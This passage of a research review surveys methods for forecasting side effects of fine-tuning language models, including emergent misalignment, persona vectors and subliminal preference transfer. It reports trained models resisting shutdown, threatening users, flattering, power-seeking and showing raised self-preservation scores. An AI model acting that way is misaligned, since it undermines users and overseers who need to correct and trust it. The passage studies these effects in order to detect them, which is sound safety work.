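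| Input | Weight change (1, 0) | Weight change (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the training example | +1 | +1 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | +0.6 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | −0.75 |

Adding (0.6, 0.8) to the training data with its old output would produce the second weight change. This preserves the output for that input but changes the output for (0, 1), which the original training left unchanged. Mixing ordinary text into a dataset may have the same drawback if the text covers only some of the behaviour the developer wants to keep.

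To test the theory, Awasthi and colleagues trained linear models and small neural networks on two groups of inputs, changed the correct outputs for a few examples from one group, and fine-tuned the models on those examples. Outputs for the other group changed more when the groups shared more directions. Penalising weight changes made them much smaller, but the side effects remained large when the groups shared many directions.

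In another experiment, the researchers spread the second group's inputs more widely, which put them further from the training examples on average. The side effects grew, and the researchers conclude that distance between inputs does not explain them. Part of the growth is arithmetic, because doubling an input in a linear model also doubles the change in its output.

The proof covers only squared loss, whereas language models normally train on the loss described at the start, which depends on the logarithm of a probability. It also assumes that the weights move so little that the gradients stay nearly constant. Because $\gamma$ depends on the least sensitive direction in the tangent space, the guarantee weakens as the number of examples grows. A language model has an output for every word in its vocabulary, so even one example can contribute thousands of directions, and the guaranteed minimum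 is probably tiny. The models in the experiments had only 80 numbers per input. Awasthi and colleagues offer the theory as a plausible explanation of the bird-name result, but they did not test it on a language model.

### Overlap in a language model

Models with 32 billion parameters show some evidence of a similar pattern. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* compares activations, which are much easier to compute than gradients for every weight. The researchers found the 128 main directions in which the original model's activations varied across the training prompts, then measured how much of each test question's activation lay along them. They expected questions with more overlap to shift in the same way as the training prompts.

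This held at the last word of the prompt in the middle of the network, where overlap explained 84% of the variation in how well the training prompts' shifts could reproduce a test question's shift, compared with 3% for overlap with random directions. In the last layer, overlap explained only 26%. These figures are averages over three combinations of model, training data and test questions, all using Qwen2.5 models fine-tuned with LoRA.

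A shift in the same direction need not make an answer harmful, so *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment* also tested whether activations from before fine-tuning could predict how harmless answers would be afterwards. For each question, the researchers measured the activation's squared length along 150 random directions. They used these 150 numbers in a regression to predict the question's average harmlessness score after training on insecure code or risky financial advice.

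The regression explained 22% to 52% of the variation in scores between questions it had not seen, depending on the data and questions. For general questions after financial training, it cut the typical error from about 26 points out of 100 to about 20. Activations from the base model, before any chat training, predicted the scores about as well.

The regression needs harmlessness scores from the fine-tuned model for some questions before it can predict the rest, so it cannot forecast the effect of an untried dataset. It also predicts the final score rather than the change, so some of its accuracy may come from identifying questions that invite harmful answers regardless of fine-tuning. It is most useful after a short trial run, when a developer who has scored a few hundred questions can use it to decide which of several thousand others to test.

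### Whether readers can foresee the effect

Reading the dataset might give a developer a list of likely side effects, which neither the bound nor the regression provides. To test how well people and models can predict side effects this way, Ye and colleagues assembled 6,575 datasets that each cause at least one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, threatening the user or adopting a 19th-century persona. Each dataset has about 150 examples, and many look like ordinary training data. One contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, yet the model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

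Ye and colleagues first found the side effects in Qwen3-1.7B, then fine-tuned five other Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on every dataset. For 72% of the datasets, the effect appeared in all five. Most of these effects therefore depend more on the data than on a quirk of one model, so predicting them from the data is a reasonable goal. But the effects that are hardest to predict also transfer less reliably. Among datasets where three model auditors had all picked the right behaviour from a list, 84% produced the effect in all five models, compared with 53% where all three had missed it. For some datasets, the effect also did not reappear when the researchers repeated the training.

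In the prediction test, machine-learning researchers read examples from 64 of the datasets and chose which of the eight behaviours each dataset would cause. Four people failed an attention check and were excluded. The other 21 made 168 predictions and were right 63% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol was right 86% of the time.

Guessing at random would have scored 50%, even with eight options, because many datasets caused several behaviours and Ye and colleagues accepted any of them as correct. They adopted this rule after the study, when they discovered how common multiple effects were. Under the original rule, which accepted only the behaviour each dataset was designed to cause, people scored 21% and the model 57%, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

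The 86% score also overstates how well the model understood the data. When it missed the intended behaviour, it usually answered that the trained model would resist shutdown, a behaviour that 67% of the datasets caused. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have scored about 67% and beaten the human experts. The model's 57% under the stricter rule is better evidence that it can find useful clues in the data.

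Developers face a harder problem because they don't know whether a dataset has a side effect. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked forecasters to estimate the probability that a given dataset would make a given model worse in a specific way, such as more deceptive or flattering. An increase in such behavior counted as a failure only if it was statistically significant and larger than the model's usual change after harmless training. The collection covers 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure.

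They scored the forecasts with AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a random case in which the failure occurred than to one in which it did not. Guessing scores 0.5. Leading models that simply read 100 examples and gave a probability scored between 0.48 and 0.65. Breaking the question into four measurements raised this to 0.80:

1. How often this kind of failure had occurred after fine-tuning other, weaker models on other datasets.
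2. How consistently the data pushes a model towards this failure, according to a model that has searched the whole dataset.
3. The strongest push towards any of the failures, on the same scale.
4. How often the original model already fails in this way.

A logistic regression combined the measurements by multiplying each by a fitted weight and turning the sum into a probability. For information about the data, it relied almost entirely on the third measurement. Whether a dataset encourages bad behaviour in general was therefore more informative than how closely it matched the failure in question, as the persona explanation of emergent misalignment would suggest. Given the same four numbers in its prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well (0.785), but its probabilities were less accurate.

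Even this forecaster leaves a lot of uncertainty. On a test set with equal numbers of failures and non-failures, it was right about 70% of the time. About 22% of the original test cases were failures. If the forecaster is equally accurate on both kinds of case, then among 1,000 cases with 220 failures it would correctly flag 154 failures and raise 234 false alarms. Only about 40% of its warnings would be right, and about 11% of the cases it didn't flag would be failures.

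Acting on the warnings is even harder. Chen and colleagues used the forecaster's measurements to help a model remove suspect examples from UltraChat, a public collection of conversations. Models trained on the remaining examples usually did better on multiple-choice tests of misalignment, but in simulated conversations with GPT-4.1, the improvement was within the margin of error.

### Length and label balance

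Less visible properties of a dataset, such as the length of its answers, can matter more than its subject. In *Latent Traits and Cross-Task Transfer*, Krishna, Naik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B separately on nine datasets, with 10,000 examples from each, and tested every version on tasks from all the subjects. The original model solved 9.8% of the school mathematics problems. Training on arithmetic raised this to 13.4%, while training on program code raised it to 19.2%. The arithmetic answers are short, whereas the code and the worked solutions to school problems are long. A model that has learned to give short answers has less room to work through a problem.

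The researchers did not vary length on its own, so code may have helped for other reasons. They tested label balance more directly, by training the model to classify product reviews by sentiment, and found that a balanced dataset can have a worse side effect than an unbalanced one. About 20% of the reviews in the original dataset were negative, and the model trained on it classified film reviews with 77% accuracy. When the researchers raised the negative share to 50%, accuracy on film reviews fell to 58%, and the model called too many of them negative. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it had learned to associate length with a negative opinion, because the negative product reviews tended to be longer.

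### Persona vectors

Activations may reveal a tendency that a reader misses. Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as a way to measure traits such as evil or flattery inside a model. A researcher prompts the original model to show a trait, then prompts it to suppress the trait, and subtracts the average activations:

$$v = \bar{h}_{\text{shown}} - \bar{h}_{\text{suppressed}}$$

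The score of any other activation $h$ is its length in the direction of $v$, called its projection:

$$s(h) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

To score a dataset for a trait, the developer runs the original model on the training answers and averages the projections of its activations onto the trait's vector. The model's own answers to the same prompts, scored the same way, provide a baseline. Suppose the vector for flattery is (3, 4), which has a length of 5. If the average activation is (2, 1) for the training answers and (1, 0) for the model's own answers, the projections are 2 and 0.6. The training answers therefore score 1.4 higher for flattery than the model's own, and training on them is likely to make the model more flattering.

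*Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that experiments by Runjin Chen and colleagues showed persona vectors can predict and control the personality shifts caused by narrow fine-tuning. It suggests this is because fine-tuning can have nearly the same effect as adding a constant vector to the model's activations. If that vector points along an existing persona direction, training on the data amounts to steering the model towards that persona. The readable traces that narrow training leaves in activations fit this explanation, since they are also roughly constant shifts.

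A projection has no natural threshold. *Neural Transparency* (2025) used persona vectors to score system prompts and found that the scale of the scores varied widely between traits, even after dividing by the length of each vector. A score of 1.4 for flattery and 0.7 for evil therefore does not mean that flattery is the bigger risk. Each score needs to be compared with a neutral dataset's score on the same trait.

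An average projection, like an average tone score, can also hide a small group of unusual examples, and even a small group can affect the model's behavior. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) induced traits such as formality and overconfidence in Llama-3.1-8B by changing the training data for only 5% of prompts. Reading the twenty answers with the highest projections takes a few minutes and would often reveal such a group.

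Persona vectors detect only the traits that a developer thought to measure, so a vector for flattery would not reveal a 19th-century persona. Bhalla and colleagues avoid this limitation by using a sparse autoencoder to find features that are significantly more common in a dataset's preferred answers than in its rejected ones. When they applied the method to Dolci, a widely used public dataset, they found that training on its preferences made models easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers. The method requires pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but a developer with ordinary fine-tuning data could instead compare the training answers with the original model's own.

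### Simulating the training with an average activation

Projections measure a tendency in the data, but they do not give the rate at which a behaviour will appear. To estimate that rate, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, imitate the effect of training by changing the original model's activations. They average the activations at the last token of each training example, multiply the result by a chosen strength, and add it to the model's activations while it answers test questions:

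$$\tilde{a} = a + \alpha\,\bar{h}_{\text{data}}$$

They tried this on datasets that pass on a preference without mentioning it, as in subliminal learning. Keyword searches and GPT-4o found nothing suspicious in the data. The table gives the share of answers in which Qwen3-14B named the target as its favourite:

| Target | Original model | After fine-tuning | Predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 30.0% | 25.8% |
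| The UK | 5.4% | 11.2% | 13.0% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 98.4% | 22.0% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 3.4% | 83.0% |

The first two predictions are close. The third correctly predicts an increase but misses nearly all of it, and the fourth has the wrong direction. A control explains part of the last error. Fine-tuning on ordinary data reduced the preference for New York City to 0.8%, so the special dataset left it slightly higher than ordinary data did. The method may have detected the effect of the data's content while missing the much larger effect of fine-tuning itself.

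The predictions also depend on the strength $\alpha$. Wang and colleagues tried a range of strengths and reported the best result, but a developer who doesn't yet know the outcome can't choose the strength that way. For Reagan, the predicted rate peaked at a strength of about 2 and dropped at 3, where the model began to produce nonsense. The method takes minutes, so it is useful for deciding which preferences to test, but its percentages are not reliable forecasts.

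### Predicting from other training runs

What happened to other models may be a better guide than anything measured in the data alone. Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, fine-tuned three models to show each of 24 traits, such as cooperation, power-seeking and caring about animals, with 50 examples per trait. They then measured how each training run affected the other 23 traits, and compared several ways of predicting the results. A correlation of 1 would mean that a method had ranked all the side effects correctly:

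| Basis for the prediction | Correlation with side effects |
|---|---|
| The same training on the other two models | 0.71 |
| A system prompt asking for the trained trait | 0.58 |
| The same model's average change after training on other traits | 0.58 |
| Forecasts by Claude Opus 5.5 | about 0.35 |
| Fine-tuning on neutral data | 0.34 |
| Correlations between the traits in people | 0.32 |
| The model's forecasts of its own changes | 0.24 |

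The third method works without considering which trait the model is learning, which means that many side effects are similar whatever the data teaches. For example, Qwen3.5-9B tended to show less care for the user and refuse fewer harmful requests after almost every training run. Its average changes correlated closely (0.88) with the differences between it and its base model, as if fine-tuning had partly undone its chat training. A developer who has fine-tuned the same model before can therefore use those results to predict much of what a new run will change.

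Other side effects depended on the trait. Training on cooperation made all three models more willing to help with harmful requests, by an average of 0.84 standard deviations. This is the opposite of what human psychology would lead us to expect, since cooperative people are usually also concerned about harm. Training a model to claim to be sentient raised its self-preservation scores by 1.10 standard deviations.

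Using a system prompt takes less compute than training another model, but it works only if the developer can describe the trait. Giving the model eight examples instead predicted the side effects poorly for the chat version of Qwen3.5-9B (0.16) and much better for its base version (0.67). The chat version's result is consistent with the earlier finding that archaic bird names in a prompt did not change a chat model's persona.

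Hunter and colleagues used one training run per trait and method, so some of the disagreement between models may be chance. Each of their datasets was also designed to show one trait strongly. A company's customer-service conversations show many traits weakly, and nobody has tested whether side effects transfer between models equally well with such data.

### A screening procedure

Each method misses effects that another can catch, and the cheap ones can narrow down what the expensive ones need to test:

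1. Ask a strong model to read the dataset and list likely side effects.
2. Compute projections for those traits and for a few standard ones, such as flattery and evil.
3. Run a small trial fine-tune on the dataset and another on a neutral control.
4. Test both trial models for the predicted effects and on a fixed general set of questions.

In the first step, the model should be able to search the whole dataset, because a sample of 100 examples could easily miss a pattern that occurs in 1% of the data. It should also rate how strongly the data encourages bad behaviour in general, since that was the most useful measurement in Chen and colleagues' forecasts. To check how often it raises false alarms, it should also be given a neutral dataset without being told which is which. If it predicts flattery for both, the prediction is of little use. This step should also include simple statistics on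 answer length, the balance of labels, and the probability of key words, because improbable words are the most likely to spread to other contexts.

The trial should use the same model as the final training if the budget allows. A smaller model or a shorter run can reveal many side effects, but neither can show that a dataset has none, because some effects are weaker in small models or appear only late in training. The developer should therefore treat a trial that finds no side effects as weaker evidence than one that finds some.

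*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes a way to track projections without generating any answers. At each checkpoint, the researchers run the model on 115 neutral prompts and project its average activation onto each trait's direction. A projection that rises steadily in the trial but not in the control indicates which behaviour to test more thoroughly.

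The fixed general set tests for side effects that nobody predicted. It should include harmful requests, factual questions, questions whose answers depend on the date, and requests for opinions and preferences. The questions should stay the same from one dataset to the next, so that the developer gradually learns how this model usually changes. If flattery has risen after 6 of the last 40 fine-tunes, 15% is a sensible starting estimate of the chance that it will rise after the next one. The developer can then raise or lower that estimate based on the forecasts and projections.
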